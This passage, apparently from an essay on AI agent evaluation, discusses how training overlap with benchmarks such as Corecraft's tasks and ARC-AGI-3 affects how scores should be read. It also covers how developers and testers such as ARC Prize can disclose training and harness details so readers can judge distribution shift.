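By this rule, Corecraft's 150 test tasks are suitable only for testing an agent that will work in Corecraft. The outside benchmarks are a better test of general skill, provided that the original GLM 4.6 hadn't trained on them. If it had, its scores would be higher both before and after the Corecraft training, so the gain is more informative than either score.

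### What developers disclose

Benchmark designers can hold tasks out only if they know what the agent trained on, and for commercial models they depend on the developer to tell them. Some developers now disclose useful details. Kutasov and colleagues state that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling those in the test. Readers can give less weight to those two models' scores and more to the 0% that Claude Opus 4.5 achieved without such training. OpenAI's statement that its models train with retained reasoning similarly helps readers interpret ARC-AGI-3 scores.

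These disclosures let a careful reader make a rough shift warning by hand, but they don't contain enough detail to compute a distance between training and test tasks. To compute one, an outsider would need the training environments, how often each occurred, the tools and harness settings, and a sample of the tasks. A developer that wants to keep its tasks secret could run the comparison itself and publish the results for each public benchmark. It would also need to describe the features it compared.

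Testers can also disclose more. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both harnesses, so an operator can look up the score from the harness closest to the one the agent will use.
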